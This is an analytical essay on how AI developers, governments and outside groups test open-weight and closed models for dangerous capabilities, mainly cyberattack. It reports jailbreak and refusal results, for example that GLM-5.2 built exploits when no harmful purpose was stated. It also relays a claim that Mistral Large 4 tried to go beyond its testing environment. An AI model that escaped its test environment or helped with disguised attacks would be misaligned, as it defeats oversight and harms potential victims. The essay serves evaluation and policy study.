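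Z.ai also published the scores behind the warning. GLM-5.3 reached 84.5% on CyberGym, the best result of any model in Z.ai's tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. That was more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%, though well below the 76.5% Z.ai measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

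This was a dangerous-capability evaluation in the full sense, because Z.ai tied the scores to a release decision. The comparison also shows that Z.ai had run ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 by August. It may have done so before releasing GLM-5.2 in June, or only when it needed a baseline for the new model.

Neither explanation for the gap in testing accounts well for the change. Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, as it had with GLM-5.2, and its ties to safety researchers probably didn't change much in two months. The model's hacking ability did change, and Z.ai also had a commercial reason to publish the scores, since the best CyberGym result in the world is good advertising as well as a warning.

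The tests affected the timing of Z.ai's weight release more than the decision to release. Z.ai's restriction on GLM-5.3 was due to last two weeks, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after that. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

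### Why open weights might let others do the testing

The developer of a closed model can suspend a tester's account, change the model partway through testing, or block the questions the tester most wants to ask. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run the same version for as long as they like, modify it, and publish the results without anyone's permission.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, encountered this difference when it tested GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude's refusals are good for safety, but they limited what SaferAI could learn about its capabilities.

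Open weights also allow many people to test the same model. Suppose ten groups each have a 20% chance of discovering a particular danger, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them discovers it is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Ten outside groups may be more likely than a developer's own small team to find a particular danger, but only if they test for it. If all ten test only for cyberattack, they have no chance of discovering a biological danger.

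Open weights improve access less for governments, because some developers of closed models give them special versions. When CAISI compared the abilities of GLM-5.2 with those of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it used versions of the closed models without the filters that surround the public ones. Open weights matter most to testers who can't get such versions, including most academics and non-profits.

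### The American government's tests

#### DeepSeek's models of 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in cyber and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1.

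CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. An updated version of R1 then answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As with other refusal tests, the difference matters more to businesses that deploy the model unmodified than to skilled attackers.

The American government's results came about 250 days after DeepSeek released R1 and about 40 days after it released V3.1. If DeepSeek had been relying on them to find out whether R1 was dangerous, it would not have known until months after the release.

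CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it too was not trying to decide whether DeepSeek should have released R1. It counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". A government with these aims has more reason to measure how far DeepSeek trails its American rivals than to investigate every way a DeepSeek model could cause a catastrophe.

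#### DeepSeek V4

CAISI was much faster with V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. It published the results on 1 May, probably within a month of the model's release. The tests covered five subjects, and only one, cyber, was a risk area. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult "capture the flag" challenges, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

To compare models across all the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from the design of school examinations. It gives each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

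probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

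CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested two. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 looked worst. Outsiders can do this kind of check on a developer's claims better than the developer can. But the eight-month estimate doesn't measure how much harm V4 could do.

#### GLM-5.2

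CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and published the assessment on 17 July. It considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, both overall and in cyber capabilities.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to check its setup. The table gives CAISI's main cyber results as percentages. For ExploitBench, CAISI used 41 recent flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript.

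| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

The ExploitBench score is close to the 24.4% that Z.ai later published for the same model, which is some reassurance about both measurements.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench without stating any malicious purpose, it never refused to build the attack.

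GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored how willingly and in how much detail the models answered, not whether the answers were correct. This makes it a refusal test, which doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

CAISI made little use of the biggest advantage open weights give a tester, which is the ability to modify the model. It left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and tested no modified versions. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss went further, and anyone with the weights, money and expertise could have done the same to GLM-5.2.

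### The British government's comparison

In July 2026, AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, published its own cyber results for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The tests included 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could do to work that needs more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

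AISI also put the models in simulated computer networks to see whether they could carry out a whole attack alone. An attack on one network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best hacking models even when it was new.

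AISI estimated from these results that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards.

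Attackers may care about price as well as ability. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, the units of text that models process, so its comparison doesn't account for the extra attempts an attacker could afford with a cheaper model.

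The simulated networks had no active defenders, which made the attacks easier than real ones. But AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about areas other than cyber.

### SaferAI and the private testers

SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 covered biology as well as cyberattacks. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch.

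SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 never refused, which seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that it refused most malicious cyber requests. The most likely reason is that CAISI's malicious requests stated a harmful purpose, while SaferAI gave the model offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of CAISI's ten attack-building tasks, which stated no harmful purpose. Reading only one of the evaluations would give a misleading idea of GLM-5.2's safeguards, so having several testers was useful.

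Security companies were the quickest to publish. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported tests by Semgrep and Graphistry nine days after GLM-5.2's release. Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested whether models could spot a common flaw that lets one user open another user's records. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives GLM-5.2's score as 39%, compared with 37% and 28% for two setups using Anthropic's Claude Code. Semgrep's own product scored between 53% and 61%. Graphistry found that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security challenges, while Graphistry's own software with Claude Opus solved 35. Both companies were partly comparing the model with their own products, and neither was assessing whether it was safe to release.

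Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* comes closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. It tested GLM-5.2 on short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. The model did best on the short tasks, solving three that required attacks with several steps. OpenAI had named Irregular among the outside testers that evaluated GPT-5.5 before release, so Irregular can also test an open-weight model before release if the developer asks.

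DeepSeek V4 attracted less attention of this kind. In July 2026, about three months after its release, the cloud company Ubicloud published a safety study it had commissioned from Superagent.sh. V4 Pro and two other open-weight models were much worse than Claude Opus 4.8 at withstanding attempts to make them misbehave. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) observes that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". This scarcity is a problem for any developer that expects outsiders to test its models.

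### How soon the results came and what they covered

The table includes the government evaluations and SaferAI's. It leaves out general science and coding tests.

| Tester | Model | Time from release to published result | Dangerous capabilities tested | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek R1 | about 250 days | cyber | US government |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 | about 40 days | cyber | US government |
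| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about a month or less | cyber | US government |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | about three months | cyber | British government |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 31 days | cyber | US government |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 45 days at most | cyber | British government |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | about five weeks or more | cyber and biology | non-profit |

Taxpayers funded every evaluation in the table except SaferAI's. DeepSeek and Z.ai got several expensive evaluations without organising them, as we would expect from the outside-testing argument. But they had no say in what the testers examined. The evaluations focus mainly on cyber, and none covers automated AI research or loss of control.

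Outsiders can study some of these neglected risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes tests of cyberattack and self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other machines. But no outside group has a duty to test every new model for every risk. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model at its release. A weaker model with unusual skill in biology might not attract any government's attention.

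### What outside testing can't replace

The most serious limitation is that the results arrive too late for the developer to withdraw the model. If CAISI had found on 8 July that GLM-5.2 could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, Z.ai could have warned people and changed its next model, but the weights would already have been public for 22 days.

Late results can still influence later releases. CAISI published ExploitBench results for GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and four weeks later Z.ai reported ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the model's weights. Z.ai might have got the idea of using ExploitBench from CAISI, but the benchmark is public and Z.ai could easily have chosen it on its own.

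Outsiders also can't see how a developer trained its model. Graphistry's researchers suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment. A developer can choose its tests knowing what it put into the training data and where a dangerous ability is most likely to appear, both of which outsiders have to guess.

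Finally, even with outside testing, the developer still decides whether to release a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel stress in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this decision rests solely on the developer's judgement, without shared standards. They note that DeepSeek released a similarly capable model within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluation. DeepSeek may have judged its model safe, but the public had to take that on trust until outsiders tested it.

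A developer can avoid much of this by letting outsiders test its models earlier. OpenAI gave the American and British institutes access to GPT-5.5 before release, and Z.ai could do the same and still release open weights. The developer of Beam, another open-weight model, considered a third-party evaluation alongside its own tests when it rated the model's chemical-weapons risk. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer also rated loss of control, the area missing from the table above.

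Z.ai moved in this direction with GLM-5.3 by giving security partners early access, but two weeks is a short time for such work. Semgrep and Graphistry produced results on GLM-5.2 within two weeks, but CAISI's broader assessment took 22 days. Governments may also be less prepared to help with open models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models' cyber risk covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

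### Openness as a defence

Supporters of open weights argue that the testing gap matters less because defenders benefit from the same models as attackers. Their best example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026. Axios reports that safeguards on American frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating the breach. The company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported on 20 July.

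Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Z.ai makes a similar case and claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Open weights also help safety researchers who need to examine a model's internals, and AISI uses open-weight models for some of its research.

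Outside tests can also show that a model is less dangerous than people feared. In July, the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model. On ExploitBench, it achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, in none of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

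Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the defensive argument is overstated. He told TechCrunch that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. Closed models have serious weaknesses too. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in models from xAI and Google, though those companies can still fix them.

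Papadatos is probably right that many defenders are slow, but this doesn't settle whether a particular release helps attackers more than defenders. A hospital with no security staff gains little from GLM-5.2, but the maintainers of Linux may gain a great deal, and their fixes help everyone who runs Linux. It also depends on how good the model is at finding flaws compared with exploiting them. Z.ai's training more than doubled the ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the balance can change between releases.

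Although the defensive benefits are a reason to publish weights eventually, they don't justify skipping testing beforehand. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the attack on Hugging Face came in mid-July. If Z.ai had held the weights back for the 22 days CAISI spent on its assessment, Hugging Face would still have had the model in time.

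## Alibaba and Mistral, which release both open and closed models

DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their flagship models, so their records can't show whether they would report more testing of a closed model. Alibaba and Mistral have released both open and closed models, so their reporting on the two can be compared. If open release were the reason for limited testing, each company should report more testing of its closed models than of its open ones.

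Of the three parts of the release-mode explanation, only the marginal-risk argument applies to a closed model. Users can't train out a closed model's safeguards, so the company can use test results to adjust them. Outsiders can't download the model, so the company can't leave the testing to them as easily. If a company reports equally little about its open and closed models, the cause is more likely to be something that affects both, such as its staff or the laws it works under.

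A company's closed models are often also its most capable, which made Meta's record hard to interpret. At Alibaba, this overlap makes the test stricter, because the closed models should get more testing both for being closed and for being more capable.

### Alibaba's Qwen models

Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, including Qwen 2.5, Qwen3-Coder and Qwen 3.6. The Future of Life Institute reviewed two of Alibaba's flagship Max models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.5 Max, and lists both as closed. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives a price of $5.00 per million tokens for the newer Qwen3.8 Max, but the price alone doesn't show that the model is closed, because companies also sell access to open-weight models.

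*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that Alibaba had published only basic tests of the safeguards on Qwen 2.5. Such tests can make models with very different capabilities look alike. In an experiment from the paper, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, although o1 answered at least 70% of the related knowledge questions correctly and Gemini about 45%.

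The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability tests for the two Max models. Alibaba therefore reported no more about the dangerous capabilities of its closed models than about those of Qwen 2.5. It may have tested how often the Max models refuse harmful requests, but the institute's notes on dangerous capabilities wouldn't cover such tests.

This result weakens the release-mode explanation but doesn't rule out an effect of release mode. A company with no other reason to test would report nothing about any of its models, open or closed. If openness discourages testing, the effect would show only at a company otherwise inclined to test. Alibaba's record shows only that keeping a model closed isn't enough to make a company report tests.

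The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba has people working on safety in both the team that builds Qwen and its security team. It also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about "misalignment propensity", meaning how a model tends to misbehave. The institute's notes on Qwen 3.5 Max have a blank for misalignment, but this may not contradict the credit. The notes cover dangerous-capability evaluations of one flagship, and the credit could refer to another kind of result or another model.

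Alibaba didn't return the institute's survey, which included six questions on outside testing before release and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. It had also published no safety framework by June 2026. The institute attributes Alibaba's rating largely to Chinese regulation and criticises Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for deferring to those rules.

Alibaba's open and closed models may look alike because the company does mainly what regulators require. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both kinds. The rules focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on the particular dangers of advanced AI. Graham Webster of Stanford similarly says in The Next Web that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A company following such rules would test its models for forbidden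 content but might never test whether they could help with a weapon.

But the rules don't prevent a company from doing more. Z.ai, which works under the same rules, published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 along with a warning about them.

### Mistral's Medium models and Large 3

Mistral has released open-weight models since its first, Mistral 7B, in 2023, but it has kept others closed, including Medium 3 (May 2025) and Medium 3.1 (August 2025). In December 2025, it published the weights of Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral's *Changelog* lists Medium 3.5 as an open-weight model released in April 2026, so the Medium series went from closed to open-weight.

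As far as the evidence shows, Mistral reported no more about its closed models than about its open ones. Özcan and colleagues found no capability testing at Mistral almost three months after it released Medium 3, a closed model. The Future of Life Institute later found none for Large 3, which is open.

Mistral also published the base version of Large 3, the model before it was trained to follow instructions. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during or after that training, so someone who wants a version of Large 3 that doesn't refuse may have little to remove. A refusal test on the finished version would reveal almost nothing about what the base version could do.

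As with DeepSeek, Mistral's silence about tests is weaker evidence because the company also keeps routine facts private. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, an academic group that studies disclosure by AI developers, gives the company zero on several questions about training data, including which public datasets it used.

Mistral has been more active in building content-safety tools. It has offered a moderation service since November 2024, and in March 2026 it added guardrails that customers can configure. In August, it introduced Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. These tools can block harmful requests, but they don't measure how much a model could help with those requests if they weren't blocked.

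### The tests on Large 4

On 6 October 2026, Mistral made Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, available through its own service. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. Nolan (2026) confirms in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the weights appeared two days late, on 29 October. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that the licence allows people to retrain the model and use it commercially, but selling it as a service requires a separate licence. That requirement won't stop an attacker who runs a private copy.

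ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that Mistral held the weights back until it had completed security tests, in which security companies, trusted partners and state institutions attacked the model to look for weaknesses. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* adds that the testers used a version with limited moderation and extended cyber capabilities. This was sensible, because that version is closer than Mistral's public one to what an attacker could make from the published weights.

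The table separates Mistral's published results on what Large 4 can do from its result on what the model will refuse.

| Test | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | 93% solved | capability |
| Reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it | 82% | capability |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, on finding, reproducing and fixing flaws | 51% | capability |
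| Openly malicious cyber requests from three public test sets | 96.6% refused | safeguards |

The first two results come from the preview, and the others from the version whose weights Mistral published.

The Cybench score is high for an open-weight model. In Meta's tests a year earlier, gpt-oss-120b solved only 11 of the 40 challenges, though Meta's setup may have differed from Mistral's.

The refusal rate was the highest Mistral measured for any open model, but it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who hides a harmful purpose, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed. A defender has to reproduce a flaw to prove that it is real, and an attacker does the same before exploiting it. Mistral says that the model can distinguish defensive from offensive work and advertises that it doesn't refuse defensive work.

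Large 4's cyber tests come close to a full dangerous-capability evaluation. According to news.at, Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and adjusted its safeguards in response. It also delayed releasing the weights so that the tests could be run. But at the preview, while partners were still testing the model, Mistral had already promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It evidently expected the results to change the safeguards but not the decision to release.

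The model also changed during the tests. Mistral kept training it for three weeks after the preview, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that work through a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral says the extra training also brought large gains in cybersecurity. Mistral measured refusals on both versions, but unless the outside testers also received updated versions, they tested a weaker model than the one people can now download.

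There is much less public evidence on dangerous capabilities other than cyberattack. The news.at account, which draws on Mistral's announcement and the model card, mentions no tests in biology or of the model's ability to act without human control. According to Cybernews, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and prevented it. This is relevant to loss of control, but his remark doesn't reveal what the model tried or how often.

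Mistral has therefore published more about the dangers of Large 4, an open-weight model, than outsiders found for the closed Medium 3. The release-mode explanation predicts the opposite. The most likely reason for the change is that Large 4 is far better at hacking, which gives Mistral more to worry about and more to advertise. Z.ai began publishing hacking scores and warning about them in similar circumstances.

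### What Mistral's leaders say

Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Mistral's own Cyber Index figures don't support the claim about cyber, because two of the six rival models scored higher, at 56% and 57%. Mistral could have used those rivals to make a marginal-risk argument, since attackers could already download something at least as good on that test. But a company can't easily advertise its model as the best at cybersecurity while arguing that it adds nothing to what attackers have.

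Mistral's main argument for openness is that defenders need models that do what they ask. According to ITPro, Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on Cybench because they refused parts of the task. These scores reflect the models' safeguards rather than their hacking ability. Anthropic had reported 93.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Mistral lets each organisation set its own security policies, which in practice makes users responsible for safeguards. This makes sense for a bank whose security team is testing the bank's own systems, because the team knows what it is allowed to attack. It doesn't stop a criminal, who can choose to have no policy. Mistral relies on refusal training to deal with such users, but they can remove it.

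Stock also says customers worry about losing access to closed models. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Stock told Nolan that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". He is right, but that also means Mistral can't cut off someone who uses Large 4 to attack a hospital.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is dismissive of catastrophic risk. Cybernews reports that after executives at American AI companies warned in September that AI could threaten humanity's existence, he called such arguments self-serving. The Future of Life Institute writes that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of the most advanced models.

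Mensch may be right about his competitors' motives, since fear of open-weight models could benefit companies that sell closed ones. But Mistral has a commercial interest in the opposite view. A model's danger doesn't depend on any company's motives, and testing could help measure it.

Mensch's opinions also bear on the ties explanation. A leader who doesn't take catastrophic risk seriously has little reason to test for it in any model, open or closed, which fits Mistral's record before Large 4. Mensch previously worked at Google DeepMind, which has strong links to safety researchers, so that kind of background evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will share their concerns. His views may also partly result from running a company that publishes weights, in which case release mode would still be influencing Mistral's testing indirectly.

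### What the EU code asks of Mistral

Mistral has reportedly committed to the EU's code of practice, but that does not necessarily require it to test for severe risks. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, as the European Commission explains. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the safety chapter asks companies to identify, assess, reduce and report risks, focusing on assessment before a model reaches the market.

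On its legal pages, Mistral classifies Medium 3, 3.1 and 3.5 as a "General Purpose AI Model", without mentioning systemic risk. It uses the same label for Large 3. If the label is correct, the safety chapter did not apply to any of these models, which could help explain why Mistral reported so little about both the closed and the open ones.

Large 4 may be different. The article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the threshold for systemic risk as more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training, although the Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, according to Computertrends. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is an assumption but a plausible one, the chips would reach the threshold after

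10²⁵ ÷ (3,800 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days.

Large 4 could well have taken longer than that to train. But news.at found no statement of its classification in Mistral's documents.

If Large 4 counts as posing systemic risk, the EU's exemptions for open-source models don't cover it, and Mistral would have to assess it whether open or closed. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral had not published a safety framework as of June 2026, four months before the preview of Large 4.

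### Habits formed on open models

The records of Alibaba and Mistral are evidence against a simple version of the release-mode explanation, that a company decides how much to test each model based on whether it will publish the weights. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that a company's usual way of releasing models affects how it tests all of them.

Such a habit could form gradually. A company that mostly publishes weights writes its documentation for people who will run the model themselves. For instance, Mistral's model card for Large 3 includes comparisons with models of similar size and instructions for running it on a machine with eight chips. A company like this also has less need for staff who monitor users, or for a helpful-only variant to show how strong its safeguards must be. When it later builds a closed model, the same people may prepare and document it in the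 same way.

A simple equation shows why comparing models within one company can't detect this:

reported testing = effect of the company's usual release mode + effect of this model's release mode + everything else about the company

Two models that the same company releases at about the same time share the first and last terms, so comparing them measures only the middle term. At Alibaba the difference is about zero, so the middle term appears to be small there, although the first term could still be large.

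Mistral's customisable guardrails may be an example of such a habit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can decide what every user may do with it. Mistral moderates its service but also lets customers set their own rules there, much as they would with a downloaded model. However, Mistral may have had a simpler reason, since business customers often want this kind of control.

A company can't use old habits as an excuse for very long. Alibaba had a closed flagship in both of the institute's last two reviews, about half a year apart, and published no dangerous-capability tests for either. Meta had published the weights of its flagships for years, yet it reported tests in every major risk area for its first closed one. Meta had also hired new people by then, which may have made its old habits easier to change.

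OpenAI's gpt-oss also fits the idea that developers carry their testing habits over between closed and open releases. OpenAI usually keeps its models closed, and it applied its usual testing to this open-weight release. But OpenAI also has strong ties to the safety community, so either its habits or those ties could explain the testing. A developer with weak ties that has usually kept its best models closed would be more informative, because it would have fewer open-model habits to carry over.

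## Google's Gemma and xAI's Grok as contrasting cases

Ties to safety researchers alone can't explain either Google's or xAI's record of publishing dangerous-capability results. Google has strong ties and publishes tests of its closed Gemini models in every major risk area, but its report on the open-weight Gemma 4 contains no dangerous-capability results. xAI has weaker ties, yet it has published biology, chemistry and cyber results for closed Grok models since August 2025.

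### What Google reported for Gemini and Gemma

Google tests Gemini against Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. The table compares the tests that the Future of Life Institute listed for Gemini 2.5 Pro with what Google published for Gemma 4.

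| Area | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | Gemma 4 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and other weapons | multiple-choice questions on virology, laboratory work and hazardous knowledge; open-ended questions led by specialists | none |
| Cyberattack | hacking challenges at three levels of difficulty; eight more on four key attack skills | none |
| AI research | five research-engineering tasks, with human experts as the baseline | none |
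| Misalignment | tests of stealth and of the model's awareness of its situation | none |

The Gemini tests produced at least one warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the critical levels for cyberattack but crossed the threshold Google had set to signal that a model was getting close to them.

Google has continued to test Gemini since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how staff and outside specialists studied real high-impact cyberattacks, estimated the cost of each step, and considered how much AI might reduce it. Google also reported tests in all four areas for Gemini 3.1 Pro, its flagship when Gemma 4 came out, and named Apollo Research as an outside tester.

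Google published the Gemma 4 weights on 2 April 2026 and the technical report three months later, according to Kili Technology, a company that sells AI training data. The models range from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has a safety section on child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The report claims "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models and "minimal policy violations", but it gives no figure for either and names no outside tester.

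Google ran these tests without safety filters, which is appropriate for an open-weight model. But it doesn't report removing the refusals it trained into Gemma 4, so the results show little about what the model could do without them.

Google does not explain why the two sets of reports differ, because it claims the testing is the same. It writes that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, repeats the claim and also gives only content-safety results.

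The claim could mean that Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Gemma 4 and kept the results private, or only that Gemma went through the same content-safety tests as Gemini. Google also says it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing" while upholding its Frontier Safety Framework, which fits either reading. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, makes the narrower claim that Gemma goes through the same "infrastructure security protocols" as Google's closed models.

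### Whether Gemma 4 was too weak to need the tests

Gemma 4 is much smaller than the Gemini flagships, so Google may have considered dangerous-capability tests unnecessary for it. This would be a version of the marginal-risk argument, which Meta used for Muse Glimmer, a model of about the same size. Meta supported the argument with biology and chemistry scores, but Google published no comparison of dangerous capabilities.

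Gemma 4 is also stronger than its size suggests. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, Google's chart gives the largest Gemma 4 a rating of 1451 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a rating of 1354. The ratings work like those in chess, so the chance that a person prefers Gemma's answer is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−97/400)) ≈ 64%

Arena measures which answers people prefer, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Still, Gemma 4 scores higher there than gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI thought gpt-oss-120b capable enough to justify testing it with malicious fine-tuning.

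Meta's tests provide more direct evidence. On virology troubleshooting, Gemma 4 scored 43.5%, almost the same as the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro (44.6%) and about twice the human experts' score. The public learned Gemma 4's score from Meta, a Google competitor. The two models' scores come from different Meta reports, so the setups may have differed slightly, and one test can't establish that the models are equally dangerous. But if this ability was worth testing in Gemini, Google had little reason to ignore it in Gemma.

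Google couldn't safely have relied on the previous generation either. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the largest model's score on Terminal Bench Hard, which tests work through a computer's command line, rose from 4% to 36%. Its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 110 to 2150. Gains like these are a reason to check whether Gemma 4 is good at cyberattack, though they don't prove that it is.

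Google's treatment of the five sizes is a further reason to doubt that capability explains how little it reported. The smallest Gemma 4 scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the largest scored 84.3%. If Google had based the amount of testing on each model's capability, it would probably have reported more about the largest. Instead, it made the same general statement about all five.

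Size could still matter through the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the largest Gemma 4, with 30.7 billion parameters, would reach the threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 30.7 billion) ≈ 54 trillion tokens

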